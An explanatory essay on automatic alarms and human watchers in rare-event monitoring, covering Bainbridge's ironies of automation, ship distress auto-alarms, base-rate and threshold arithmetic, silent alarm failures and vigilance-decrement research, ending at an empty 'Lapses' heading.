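# Automatic alarms and human watchers in monitoring for rare abnormalities

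## Why watching for rare events is given to machines

Monitoring for rare abnormalities means noticing an event that almost never happens but matters a great deal when it does, such as a pump overheating in a chemical plant, a distress call at sea, or a patient's heart stopping at night. One way to do it is to post a watcher, a person who looks for the abnormality without being prompted by a signal. The other is to install an alarm, a signal that a device gives when a measured quantity or computed score crosses a threshold. The alarm is meant to alert a person, called the responder, who decides what to do. Process plants, ships and hospitals all rely on alarms with responders, and the people who oversee AI agents (programs that carry out computer tasks largely by themselves) now face the same choice between watchers and alarms.

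Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) sets out the classic argument for automatic alarms. It concerns plants where automatic controllers do the routine work and a human operator deals with whatever goes wrong. Drawing on laboratory work such as N. H. Mackworth's (1950), Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. People therefore cannot monitor for unlikely abnormalities, and an automatic alarm connected to a sound has to do it instead. But somebody still has to notice if the alarm stops working. That again means watching something that hardly ever changes, and an operator whose equipment has run well for a long time will not watch it closely.

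Bainbridge considered the usual remedies for that last difficulty and was unconvinced by them. Managers can make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Others had proposed artificially raising the rate of signals to keep the operator attentive, but she objected that if the extra signals were computer failures, operators would stop trusting the computer. She recommended giving the operator artificial help, "if necessary even alarms on alarms". This only postpones the problem, because the second alarm can break too.

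"Impossible" is a strong word for what happens after half an hour. If people only get worse at the task, an employer could change the watcher every twenty minutes, and the argument for the alarm would then be partly about wages. Concluding that an alarm must do the job because people cannot also assumes that somebody can say in advance which measurement will go wrong, and by how much. The paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, with no new data. It is good at showing where trouble can come from, but it cannot show how often trouble occurs. Strauch's 2017 tribute, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, reported that about 1,800 scholarly works had cited the paper by late 2016 and judged that the problems it raised were still unresolved. The citation count measures the paper's influence and adds no support for the half-hour figure.

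Alarms would still be useful even if people never tired. A sound reaches someone who is looking the other way or standing at the far end of the room. One system can compare thousands of variables with their limits at once. Bainbridge pointed out that in a plant with many control loops, an operator cannot get quickly to the right part of the plant without alarms. A device also stays where it is installed and costs less than people working in shifts.

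### The distress alarm on merchant ships

Merchant shipping adopted the alarm decades before Bainbridge wrote, and the reasons people gave at the time had more to do with wages and sleep than with attention. *Safety in Ships*, a newspaper notice of a new device from Marconi's Wireless Telegraph Company, reported that many of the smaller vessels carried only one wireless operator, so the radio watch lasted eight hours a day. Sending and receiving messages took up most of those hours, leaving little time for the general listening in which operators heard most distress calls.

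Marconi's solution was a receiver that rang a bell when it detected a special call. The call had to differ from ordinary Morse, so it used four-second dashes with one-second gaps, according to the History of Science Museum in Oxford. An electromechanical selector timed the dashes, with some tolerance, and sounded the alarm at a threshold of three correctly spaced dashes in a row. Requiring only one dash might have let stray signals ring the bell all night, while requiring ten might have made the receiver miss a faint call broken up by static.

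In March 1920 a member of the British Parliament asked whether such a device would let small ships sail without special wireless operators. The government replied that whether the apparatus could replace a watcher was still under consideration, but that it "could not in any event replace a certificated wireless operator" (Hansard, 1920, the official record of debates). Even if the bell alerted the crew, someone still had to understand the message that followed.

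Even an alert human watcher could miss a signal if other work took them away from their post. Hansard (1922) records a minister describing a case in which a ship allegedly missed a distress signal, and life was lost, because the watcher was away from the wireless on other work. The allegation was unproven, as legal proceedings against the master had only begun, but such a failure is easy to imagine on a ship with a small crew.

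Cost was another reason to use automatic alarms. Marine Review (1929), reporting on that year's international conference on safety at sea, put the cost of the equipment, its upkeep and one operator at $1,500 or more per ship per year, or at least $15 million for the 10,000 ships that had radio. Listening round the clock would have taken more operators. Under the later American statute printed in govinfo's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, a cargo ship with a radiotelegraph station but no automatic alarm must carry at least two radio officers and keep a continuous watch; with the alarm, it needs only one officer and eight hours of watch a day. Passenger ships must carry two officers either way. The Evening Star's *Automatic SOS* (1937) reported from Washington that the radio operators' union opposed the alarm because it would permit the elimination of two of the three daily watches. The union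 had jobs to protect, but the eight-hour rule for cargo ships does permit that reduction.

The 1929 conference also addressed who notices when an alarm has failed, a question Bainbridge would ask half a century later. Its convention, which the British *Merchant Shipping (Safety And Load Line Conventions) Act 1932* reproduces, required the operator to connect the alarm receiver to the aerial when going off watch, test it, and report to the bridge whether it worked. The crew had to test it at least once every 24 hours and record the test in the ship's log. An American rule, *Tests of radiotelegraph auto alarm*, called for two checks. The first used artificial dashes to see whether the alarm responded. The second compared what the alarm receiver picked up on its normal antenna with what the main receiver picked up, and would reveal an alarm whose bell worked but whose receiver was picking up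 no signals.

A scheduled test is a better answer than "alarms on alarms", at least for a device this simple. The crew tests it daily, so nobody has to watch it constantly for a rare failure. Between tests, however, the crew can't tell whether the alarm is silent because it is broken or because the sea is quiet.

### From sensor to action

In every alarm system, a sensor measures something, a rule compares the measurement with a threshold, a signal goes out, a responder notices it, and somebody acts. On the ship, the sensor was the receiver on its aerial, the rule required three dashes, the signal was the bell, the responder was the operator, and the action was whatever the bridge did about the vessel in distress.

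The first three links fail in mechanical ways. The aerial may be disconnected, or nobody may have thought to measure the quantity that matters. The threshold may be too high or too low. The bell may ring in an empty room, so the convention required a warning to sound in the wireless room, the operator's cabin and the bridge at once until someone stopped it. The only switch was in the wireless room, presumably so that nobody could silence the bell without getting up and going there.

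Responding to an alarm takes more steps than it seems to. Stanton, in *Alarm initiated activities*, divided the response into six activities: observe, accept, analyse, investigate, correct and monitor. His example is an operator filling a tank through a pipe with a valve and a pump. An alarm sounds because the pump has overheated. The operator hears it (observe), presses a key to acknowledge it (accept), and quickly judges whether to ignore it, watch it, try a superficial fix or look for the cause (analyse). The pump may be faulty, the storage vessel empty, the supply pipe blocked or leaking, or the valve shut. The alarm is the same in all four cases because it indicates only that one quantity has crossed a threshold. So the operator looks for the cause (investigate), finds the valve shut and opens it (correct), and checks the pump occasionally until the alarm clears (monitor).

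Each of these can go wrong in its own way:

- **Observe.** The operator is busy with something else, or there is too much information, or the operator expects a normal reading and sees one.
- **Accept.** People sometimes press the key just to stop the noise. On some panels the flashing light then turns steady, and the record of when the alarm came, and in what order, goes with it. Stanton mentions a system that could present up to 200 alarms and required operators to accept each one individually; its designers thought this no great burden, and he objected that it kept operators from getting any further.
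- **Analyse.** The operator misreads what the alarm means and picks the wrong course.
- **Investigate.** In experiments by Neville Moray and I. Rotenberg that Stanton cites, people dealing with one fault would not act on another, so that a later and more serious fault could wait a long time.
- **Correct.** The operator may not know what an action will do, or may wrongly assume that a colleague has already taken it.
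- **Monitor.** Plants respond slowly, and someone who expects the fix to have worked can read a normal value where there is an abnormal one.

Stanton based the model on control-desk engineers' accounts of what they did and on a large review of earlier research. He called the orderly sequence in the pump example idealised, since engineers may skip a stage or try a quick fix to see what happens. The model is very useful as a list of places to look when a response fails, but it does not include figures for how often each stage fails.

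Bainbridge adds a difficulty that underlies all six. Skills fade without use, and the operator of a plant that seldom goes wrong gets little practice at putting it right. Frequent alarms would at least provide that practice. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training operators.

All of this takes time, which some failures do not allow. The alternative is an automatic block, or interlock, which stops the action when the measurement crosses the threshold, without waiting for a person. Bainbridge based the choice on how fast a failure develops and how easily and cheaply the process can be stopped. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, the machine should do it. An aircraft cannot be shut down in flight, so a machine or a person must stabilise it. If the process can safely run on for several minutes, a person has time to diagnose the problem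 and shut the process down by hand, and well-drilled manual responses can sometimes give a little more time. But for failures that unfold within a few seconds, as in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever the investment. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

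A block triggered by mistake is more disruptive than a false alarm, because it stops a healthy plant rather than taking up a few minutes of the responder's time.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A kitchen smoke detector illustrates the remaining terms. Suppose a household cooks 1,000 dinners, and a pan catches fire at two of them. The base rate, the share of all cases in which the abnormality is present, is 2 in 1,000. The detector sounds for one fire, a hit, and stays silent for the other, a miss, so its hit rate and miss rate are both 50 percent. Toast also sets it off at 30 of the 998 dinners without a fire, so its false-alarm rate, the share of normal cases in which it sounds, is about 3 percent.

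Toast set off 30 of the 31 alarms the household heard, so the 3 percent is not the share of alarms that are false. The share that are true is 1 in 31, and it depends on the base rate as well as on the detector. Papers on classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, call the miss rate the false-negative rate, the false-alarm rate the false-positive rate, and the share of alarms that are true the positive predictive value.

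The household can reduce false alarms from toast in two ways. It can adjust the detector so that only thicker smoke sets it off. This raises the threshold, which means fewer false alarms but very likely more missed fires. Or it can buy a detector that is better at telling toast from a burning pan. This raises the sensitivity, which is how well the device separates abnormal cases from normal ones, and can reduce both kinds of error together. (Medical papers often use "sensitivity" for the hit rate alone.) If the same detector is wired to a valve that cuts off the gas, it becomes an automatic block, and a false alarm from toast also interrupts the cooking.

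### Bainbridge's warnings

Bainbridge argued that alarms are necessary, but in the same paper she also described how they can go wrong. Her first worry was that there would be too many of them, because a proliferation of flashing red lights "will confuse rather than help". Donald Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, made a similar complaint about equipment in which every instrument has its own single threshold and buzzer. Each buzzer may be reasonable by itself, but the responder has to deal with all of them.

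Her second warning was that automatic control can hide faults. A controller that keeps a variable steady also corrects for the early effects of a failure, so no trend shows until the failure is beyond control. Norman described how this happened to a China Airlines 747 in 1985. The outer right engine slowly lost power, which would have turned the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. The aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. In another case, which a crew reported in 1987, the autopilot held an aircraft level while fuel leaked from one side. The crew discovered the leak because the flight engineer noticed a tank losing fuel while he was drawing only from a different one.

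In both cases the autopilot was turning the control wheel in front of the pilots, so the information was technically available. Norman concluded that the problem was poor feedback rather than automation itself. He imagined an autopilot that would alert the crew when it was correcting more than usual, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to give this kind of feedback well. Bainbridge had already asked for something similar, automatic equipment that also checks for unusual movement in the variables it controls. A few incidents can show that masking happens but not how common it is, and Norman noted that accident rates had fallen as automation spread.

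Bainbridge's last warning is that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Engineers often prefer performance to decline gradually, but Bainbridge thought this was the wrong aim for a computer that a person has to monitor, because a gradual decline is hard to notice. Making failure obvious is even harder with an alarm, because a broken alarm is silent, just as a working one is on an ordinary day. American rules for the ship's radio alarm required the bell to ring both for a distress signal and when the alarm system itself failed. It rang in the operator's cabin and on the bridge until somebody turned it off.

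## The arithmetic of alarms for rare events

In the kitchen example, one alarm in 31 was for a real fire, and fires were fairly common, at 2 dinners in 1,000. Collisions, break-ins and plant failures are often far rarer, and when they are, even a very good device gives mostly false alarms. The share of alarms that are true depends on the base rate p, the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F.

Take N cases. Of these, pN are abnormal, and the device signals pHN of them. The other (1 − p)N are normal, and (1 − p)FN of them set off the alarm as well. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms, with N cancelling out, gives

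share of alarms that are true = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

Bayes' theorem converts the chance of an alarm when something is wrong into the chance that something is wrong when there is an alarm. People tend to confuse the two. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates the mistake with a medical test that is right for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy people, when only one person in 10,000 has the disease. In a million people, 100 are sick and 99 of them test positive. But 1 percent of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999, also test positive. So 99 of the 10,098 positives are true, or about 1 in 100.

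Such an alarm can still be useful. It multiplies the odds of an abnormality by H/F, here 99, which raises them from 1:9,999 to 1:101. Somebody who checks every alarm looks at 1 percent of the cases and finds 99 percent of the abnormalities. That is worthwhile if a check takes ten seconds, but not if it means evacuating a building.

For half the alarms to be true, there must be as many true alarms as false ones, so pH = (1 − p)F, which gives F = pH/(1 − p). With the same p and H, F is about 0.0099 percent, or one normal case in 10,100. The device would have to cut its false alarms to about a hundredth of their present number. Raising H to 100 percent at the present false-alarm rate would increase the share of true alarms only from 0.98 percent to 0.99 percent.

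One way to get F that low is to sound an alarm only when two such devices both trigger. If their errors are independent, the joint hit rate is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98 percent, and the joint false-alarm rate is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Half the alarms are then true. Marconi's requirement of three dashes in a row used the same principle of repeated evidence. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because toast that sets off one smoke detector will probably set off another on the same ceiling.

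When abnormalities are this rare, the share of an alarm's silences that are correct stays close to 100 percent whatever its hit rate, as Axelsson points out. In the million cases above, the device stays silent 989,902 times, and in only one of those cases was an abnormality present. An alarm with a cut wire, which could never sound, would still be correct 99.99 percent of the time.

### Collision warnings and intrusion detectors

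Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, applied this reasoning to devices that warn a driver of an impending crash. Engineers had used cheap, reliable radar and accurate algorithms for particular kinds of crash to build systems with high hit rates and low false-alarm rates. Even so, the probability of a collision given an alarm could be quite low because collisions are rare. Their argument is analytical, so its force depends on how rare collisions are and how often the devices go off.

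*SAfety VEhicles using adaptive Interface Technology (Task 9)* (Smith and Zhang, 2004), a literature review from a car-parts manufacturer, cites an estimate that a given driver has a rear-end collision about once in 25 years. It also describes a road trial of a forward-collision warning in which the first fifteen drivers received about 1.5 alerts an hour. At that rate, someone who drove for an hour a day would get about 13,700 alerts per collision. The industry guideline mentioned in the review recommends less than one nuisance alert a week, but even one a week would add up to 1,300 over the 25 years.

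That comparison is a little unfair, because a warning before a near miss is also worth having, and near misses are more common than crashes. Smith and Zhang allow for this and still expect nuisance alerts that come more than once an hour to outnumber appropriate ones by several orders of magnitude. But p depends partly on how the abnormality is defined. An engineer who counts hard braking as the abnormality will report a much better alarm than one who counts only crashes, even with the same device.

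Axelsson wrote mainly about intrusion detection software, which searches a computer network's records for signs of a break-in. He imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users, which might produce 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so p is 2 in 100,000. A single security officer, probably with other duties, would receive the alarms.

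With a perfect hit rate and an F of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of this officer's alarms are true. With a more realistic hit rate of 70 percent, it is 58 percent. Now let F rise to 1 in 1,000, which sounds excellent for almost any classifier. Treating each group of ten records as one event, the site has 100,000 events a day, so the officer gets about 100 false alarms and at most two true ones. Axelsson concluded that designers should compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect, rather than with the number of false alarms that could possibly occur. (His own terms slip now and then: he writes of a "50% false alarm rate" where he means that half the alarms are false.)

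He then compared published tests of real detectors with his requirement of a 70 percent hit rate at 1 false alarm per 100,000 events. Several had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, and he estimated that between one in 10 and one in 1,000 of their alarms would have been true. A few of the best came close to the target. However, the most ambitious test used simulated traffic, and export restrictions prevented him from getting its data. He concluded that nobody had shown that detectors could meet the standard in real use, but he thought proving that they couldn't would take just as much work.

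A more recent and bleaker figure comes from a study cited by Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*. At one large security centre, only about 0.01 percent of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. This is the share of alarms that were true at a single site. It doesn't give the hit rate, because an attack that set off no alert would not be counted.

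### Where to put the threshold

Many detectors compute a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which the alarm sounds. Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, recommended decision analysis for choosing a threshold that suits the situation and purpose.

Suppose a case produces a certain score, and let L be the number of times likelier that score is when something is wrong than when all is well. Staying silent costs something if the case is abnormal, and sounding the alarm costs something if it is normal. Weighting each cost by its probability, the alarm should sound when p × L × (cost of a miss) is greater than (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). Rearranged, the rule is to sound the alarm when

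L > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Here the harm of a miss is measured relative to a hit, and the harm of a false alarm relative to correct silence. A lower base rate raises the threshold, and a more harmful miss lowers it. If the base rate is 1 in 10,000 and both errors are equally harmful, the evidence has to favour an abnormality by 9,999 to 1. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, 100 to 1 is enough.

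Engineers often plot the choice of threshold as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis, the hit rate on the vertical axis, and one point for each possible threshold. The detector signals everything at the top right, where the threshold is very low, and nothing at the bottom left, where it is very high. The slope at any point equals L, so the best threshold is where the slope equals the right-hand side of the rule. An appendix from the National Academies gives a cancer screening example in which early detection gains half a year of life and a false positive carries a risk equivalent to losing 0.05 years, so a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If one person in 1,000 had the disease, the best point would be where the slope is about 100, far down at the left of the curve.

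The table shows how the cost of a miss affects the number of false alarms. The figures are for the detector with 99 percent hits and 1 percent false alarms, with its threshold now set by the rule. Its scores for normal and abnormal cases are assumed to follow two bell curves of equal width. Each row covers a million cases, 100 of them abnormal.

| Cost of one miss, in false alarms | L needed to sound the alarm | Abnormalities signalled | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
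|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,999 | 64 | 8 | 88% |
| 100 | 100 | 91 | about 460 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 97 | about 2,400 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 99 | about 10,000 | 1% |

The detector is equally sensitive in every row, and only the threshold changes. Lowering it to get the last two extra hits adds some 7,600 false alarms. Accepting them may well be the right choice if a miss means a death and a false alarm means a minute's walk down a corridor. Raising the threshold until half the alarms were true would leave about 19 of the 100 abnormalities undetected, so a low share of true alarms is not in itself a sign of bad design.

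Less extreme costs can lead to the same conclusion. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives an example in which an undetected disease has a cost of 95, a detected and treated one 15, and an unneeded intervention 5. With those costs, a doctor should intervene whenever the probability of disease exceeds 5/85, or about 6 percent. At that threshold, there are 16 needless interventions for every useful one.

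It isn't clear that designers often do this calculation. Wickens and Colcombe write in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information* (2007) that designers typically set the threshold low because they assume misses are worse than false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) found that designers often ignore the base rate when making this trade-off. They considered this a common reason that alarms go off falsely and people then stop using them.

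### Counting the responder

The threshold rule counts every hit as a success. That is reasonable for an automatic block, but an alarm is useful only if the responder acts on it.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the alarm and the person as two detectors in a single system. Both receive noisy information about the same process, with some of the noise common to both. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the device its best hit and false-alarm rates. Sorkin and Woods found that this threshold does not give the best joint performance of device and person, and that designers could substantially improve joint performance by accounting for the operator's workload when they set it.

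A much cruder version multiplies the hit rate, H, by r, the chance that the responder acts on a true alarm, to give the chance that an abnormality gets a response. For a device with a hit rate of 0.99 and a responder who acts on half of true alarms, that chance is 0.99 × 0.50, or about 0.50. For a device with a hit rate of 0.80 and a responder who acts on nine in ten, it is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. The second device misses twenty times as many abnormalities, but more abnormalities get a response. For the first device to do as well, its responder would have to act on at least 73 percent of true alarms.

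These values of r are only illustrative, but r could fall even if the responder still trusts the alarms, because the responder may run out of time. Suppose a team can check 1,000 alarms per million cases and picks them at random. With the threshold in the last row of the table, it gets about 10,100 alarms, checks a tenth of them, and finds about 10 of the 100 abnormalities. With the threshold in the second row, it gets about 550 alarms, checks them all, and finds 91.

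Operators often respond slowly or not at all when few warnings are true, according to Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995). Axelsson cites a 1948 source for the advice that burglars should try an alarmed building during normal working hours, because staff who are used to false alarms are likely to ignore one more. An intruder can therefore choose the moment when r is lowest. Some people disconnect the device, which makes r zero whatever H is. Stanton et al., in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, report Sorkin's 1989 suggestion that people were regularly disabling warning systems in locomotives, aircraft and process plants.

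The multiplication is too pessimistic if responders are good at choosing which alarms to ignore. A nurse who glances at the patient before deciding may skip half the alarms but hardly any of the true ones, because the glance provides fresh evidence. If the nurse looks instead at a screen fed by the same loose sensor, the screen will show the same wrong number that set off the alarm, an example of the shared noise in Sorkin and Woods' model, and the nurse will have little chance of telling a true alarm from a false one.

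The model also allows for people noticing abnormalities without an alarm, which the multiplication leaves out, so a poor alarm could be worse than none. Wickens and Colcombe summarise the result by saying that a person with an alarm may do better than the person alone only when the false-alarm rate is relatively low.

### Alarms that fail silently

So far H has described an alarm that works. Suppose instead that an alarm fails about once in ten years, that nothing reveals the failure, and that a technician tests it once a year and repairs it if necessary. The failure is equally likely at any point between two tests, so on average the alarm has been dead for six months when the technician finds out. Six months in ten years is 5 percent of the time. More generally, the share of time an alarm is dead is about

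(failures per year × years between tests) / 2

as long as failures are much rarer than tests. (The exact figure here is 4.8 percent, because an alarm that is already dead cannot fail again before the next test.)

An alarm that has a 99 percent hit rate but is dead five percent of the time detects about 94 abnormalities in 100, and five of the six misses happen while it isn't working. Those misses are clustered, since the alarm is dead for half a year while people go on trusting it. Control-room operators in Ohio trusted a failed alarm for part of the afternoon before the blackout of August 2003. The five percent figure is too low if the emergency itself can disable the alarm, for example when a fire burns through the cable.

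#### Periodic tests

Testing more often shortens the dead time in proportion. A monthly test would cut it to about 0.4 percent, and a daily test, such as the 1929 convention required on ships, would cut it to a little over an hour a year. Without tests, there is a 63 percent chance that the alarm is dead after ten years.

More frequent testing helps only up to a point. If each daily test takes ten minutes and the alarm is off during the test, testing disables it 0.7 percent of the time, about fifty times as much as the failures would. Tests also take up people's time, and a technician can forget to switch the alarm back on.

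A test that misses some kinds of failure is a more serious problem. Suppose a daily test can reveal only four-fifths of the possible failures. The rest accumulate undetected, and over ten years of service the alarm is dead for about 9 percent of the time on average. With a complete test just once a year, it would be dead for less of the time. On American ships, the extra check on the alarm's reception covered one kind of failure that would otherwise have been missed.

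#### Heartbeat signals

A heartbeat is a signal that a device sends regularly, say once a minute, to show that it is still running. If the signal stops, a receiver elsewhere gives a warning, so people find out about a failure within minutes instead of months. Most of the remaining dead time is then spent repairing the alarm. Two days of repair every ten years is about 0.05 percent of the time.

A heartbeat reveals only failures that stop it. A program can keep sending its signal every minute even though the sensor it reads has been painted over. A heartbeat is therefore best combined with an occasional full test, in which somebody makes real smoke, or something close to it, and checks that the bell rings at the other end. The receiver can also fail silently, which is Bainbridge's problem of alarms on alarms again.

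The heartbeat warning is also an alarm for a rare event, so the formula at the start of this section applies to it too. At one beat a minute, there are 525,600 beats a year. If the network loses one beat in 100,000, the receiver gives about five false warnings a year. With one real failure every ten years, only about 2 percent of its warnings are true. If the losses are independent, waiting for three missed beats in a row removes nearly all the false warnings and delays a true one by only two minutes.

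#### A second alarm

Suppose two alarms fail independently and each is dead for 5 percent of the time. If the technician tests both on the same day, they are dead together for about 0.3 percent of the time. This is more than 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent, because both are most likely to be dead just before the test. Adding the second alarm therefore reduces the dead time by a factor of about 15.

Two alarms often don't fail independently. They may share a power supply, a sensor, a piece of software, or a technician who makes the same mistake on both. Suppose one failure in ten has a shared cause that disables both alarms. Such failures happen once in a hundred years, and with a yearly test they leave both alarms dead for 0.5 percent of the time. Separate failures that overlap bring the total to nearly 0.8 percent, more than double the figure for independent alarms. A third alarm with the same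 weakness would only reduce it to about 0.5 percent. At that point, a separate power supply or a different kind of sensor would help more than another identical alarm.

If two working detectors each miss 1 percent of abnormalities independently, both will miss only 1 in 10,000, but two copies of the same detector will tend to miss the same abnormalities.

A second alarm also adds false alarms if either device can call the responder. If their errors are independent, the false-alarm rate in the worked example nearly doubles, and the share of alarms that are true falls from about 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Requiring both to trigger, as in the earlier example, removes most of the false alarms, but if either device fails silently, the pair raises no alarm.

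### Finding the numbers

All of these formulas need measured or guessed numbers, and the base rate is usually the hardest to find. If a plant has run through 10,000 cases without an abnormality, the true base rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. With 99 percent hits and 1 percent false alarms, the share of alarms that are true could be anything from practically zero to about 3 percent. Axelsson called his own probabilities subjective and wanted later work to measure them. The base rate is also unmeasured for automatic checks on AI agents, where p is the share of actions that are really harmful.

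False-alarm rates are easier to measure than hit rates because normal cases are plentiful, but they apply only to the conditions in which they were measured. In the simulated intrusion test, the attacks changed between training and testing, but Axelsson suspected that the ordinary traffic did not. If so, detectors with a narrow definition of normal traffic would have given fewer false alarms than they would on a live network. Real abnormalities are scarce, so testers have to stage them to measure hit rates. In that test, detection fell sharply when the attacks were new to the detectors.

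How bad a miss is compared with a false alarm depends partly on who bears the consequences. At sea, the shipowner paid for the radio watch, and people on another vessel drowned if the watch missed their call. An owner and a passenger could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms or 10,000. In the table, moving from the first ratio to the second raises the number of false alarms from 460 to 10,000.

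In 2000 Axelsson knew of no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate, so he relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and large ships. He inferred from them that most operators would lose all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. Yet the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that police in Salt Lake City responded to thousands of alarm calls in 1999, though only 0.3 percent of them resulted from crime.

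## Experiments on people watching without alarms

Psychologists can measure a watcher's hit rate and false-alarm rate just as engineers measure a detector's. They began doing so because of a radar problem in the Second World War. British aircrews hunting German submarines over the Bay of Biscay had to watch a screen for small blips of light. The longer they watched, the more blips they missed, even though they were well trained and had good reason to concentrate. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter, the Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

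### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth built the Clock Test, a simple imitation of the radar screen, in which a pointer moved around a blank face. *Vigilance*, a review about sentry duty (See, 2014), gives the normal movement as 0.3 inches every second. Occasionally the pointer jumped 0.6 inches instead, and the watcher had to press a key. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* reports 12 of these double jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* reports about 12 per half-hour. The base rate of double jumps was therefore between 1 in 150 and 1 in 100 movements.

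Among people who watched the clock for two hours without a break, detections fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the session. This fall is called the vigilance decrement, and hundreds of later experiments have also found it. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the research from Dalhousie University, reproduces curves from three laboratories that used about 30 signals an hour. The hit rate fell from about 85 percent to 75 percent in one laboratory, and from around 70 percent to just above 50 percent in the other two. Even at the start, watchers missed between 15 and 33 percent of the signals.

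In Mackworth's other variations, people who watched for half an hour, rested for half an hour and then watched again recovered completely. Others had to listen for a telephone while watching and did worse overall. But when a phone message after an hour encouraged them to try harder, their detections rose sharply. A third group had a second display, on which an aircraft appeared to enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had told them to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but this made no difference.

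The contrast suggests that the telephone call helped because it interrupted the watch. *The vigilance decrement* takes this view and groups the call with the rest break. But the call also encouraged the watcher, so this condition alone cannot separate the effect of interruption from that of encouragement. Mackworth also found that telling people how well they were doing could reduce or remove the decrement.

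### What declines

A watcher may miss more signals because a double jump has become harder to tell from a single one, which is a loss of sensitivity. The watcher may also see the jumps as well as before but want to be surer before pressing the key, which is a stricter threshold. A rest or a clearer display might restore sensitivity, while an employer could lower the threshold just by making it clear that false alarms do little harm.

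A stricter threshold may even be reasonable. Under the rule for setting alarms, a lower base rate calls for stronger evidence, and people need time on watch to learn how rare the signals are. On this explanation, some of the decrement comes from people correcting an initial overestimate of how common signals are. *The vigilance decrement* describes Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 published studies, which supports this explanation. People at first reported more signals than there were, then cut back until their reports roughly matched the true number.

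False alarms should show whether watchers have adopted a stricter threshold or lost sensitivity. A stricter threshold should lower both hits and false alarms, while a loss of sensitivity should lower hits but leave false alarms level or raise them. Researchers first applied this test in 1963 and got opposite results. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a stricter threshold and no loss of sensitivity, although their watchers' hit rate did not fall much in the first place. Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found a loss of sensitivity, even in a forced-choice test, where the person must pick one of several alternatives as the signal and so reluctance to report cannot explain the result.

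Raja Parasuraman (1979) proposed that whether sensitivity declines depends on the kind of task. In one experiment, people listened to a series of sounds for three 15-minute blocks. Some heard bursts of noise and had to notice when one contained a tone. Others heard the same tone repeatedly and had to notice when it was slightly louder, which meant comparing it with a remembered standard. The sounds came either 15 or 30 times a minute. Hits and false alarms declined in all four conditions, probably because people's threshold for reporting a signal became stricter. Sensitivity declined only when people had to compare loudness from memory at the faster rate.

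A meta-analysis of 138 conditions from 42 studies, by Judi See and colleagues (1995), found losses of sensitivity in many more kinds of task. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions, and the average fall was 0.73 times the typical random variation in the scores. The fall tended to be largest when signals differed physically from the background, people had to compare them with a remembered standard, and events came quickly.

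#### Too few false alarms

All these measurements of sensitivity depend on counting false alarms, and most watchers give hardly any. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains that if the false-alarm rate is already near zero when the watch starts, it has no room to fall. A watcher whose threshold becomes stricter then has fewer hits and the same number of false alarms, exactly as if sensitivity had declined.

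Suppose a person watching Mackworth's clock detects 85 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and presses the key for 1 ordinary movement in 1,000, which is about two false alarms. In the next half-hour, the hit rate drops to 75 percent. If only the threshold has changed, and the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, the watcher should now give one false alarm an hour. If the watcher has lost sensitivity but kept the same threshold, there should still be about four an hour. The researcher has to distinguish between these explanations using one person's few false alarms.

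Thomson and colleagues (2016) showed how the confusion could arise. People read a series of words and responded to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, the other words included animals without four legs, which were easy to mistake for targets and appeared as often as targets did. These similar animals produced enough false alarms to measure. When the researchers included all the words in the analysis, sensitivity seemed to decline. When they compared the targets with only the similar animals, the threshold became stricter but sensitivity did not change.

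This is good evidence that some of the losses See and colleagues counted were not real, but it doesn't rule out all of them. Many of Jane Mackworth's conditions produced plenty of false alarms, and her forced-choice result did not depend on the threshold. *The vigilance decrement* accepts that a low false-alarm rate can create an apparent loss, but says that rejecting losses of sensitivity altogether is unwarranted.

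Skinner and Giesbrecht suggest a different task. People watch a stream of pictures, most of which last 800 milliseconds, and respond to the one in ten that lasts 1,120 milliseconds. Detections decline within about three minutes, so a researcher can measure the decline many times in one session. But people give few false alarms in this task too. The researcher would have to encourage more of them through the instructions or rewards, and Skinner and Giesbrecht knew of no study that had done so. Encouraging false alarms would also make the task less like real watching, where they are normally rare.

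#### Lapses

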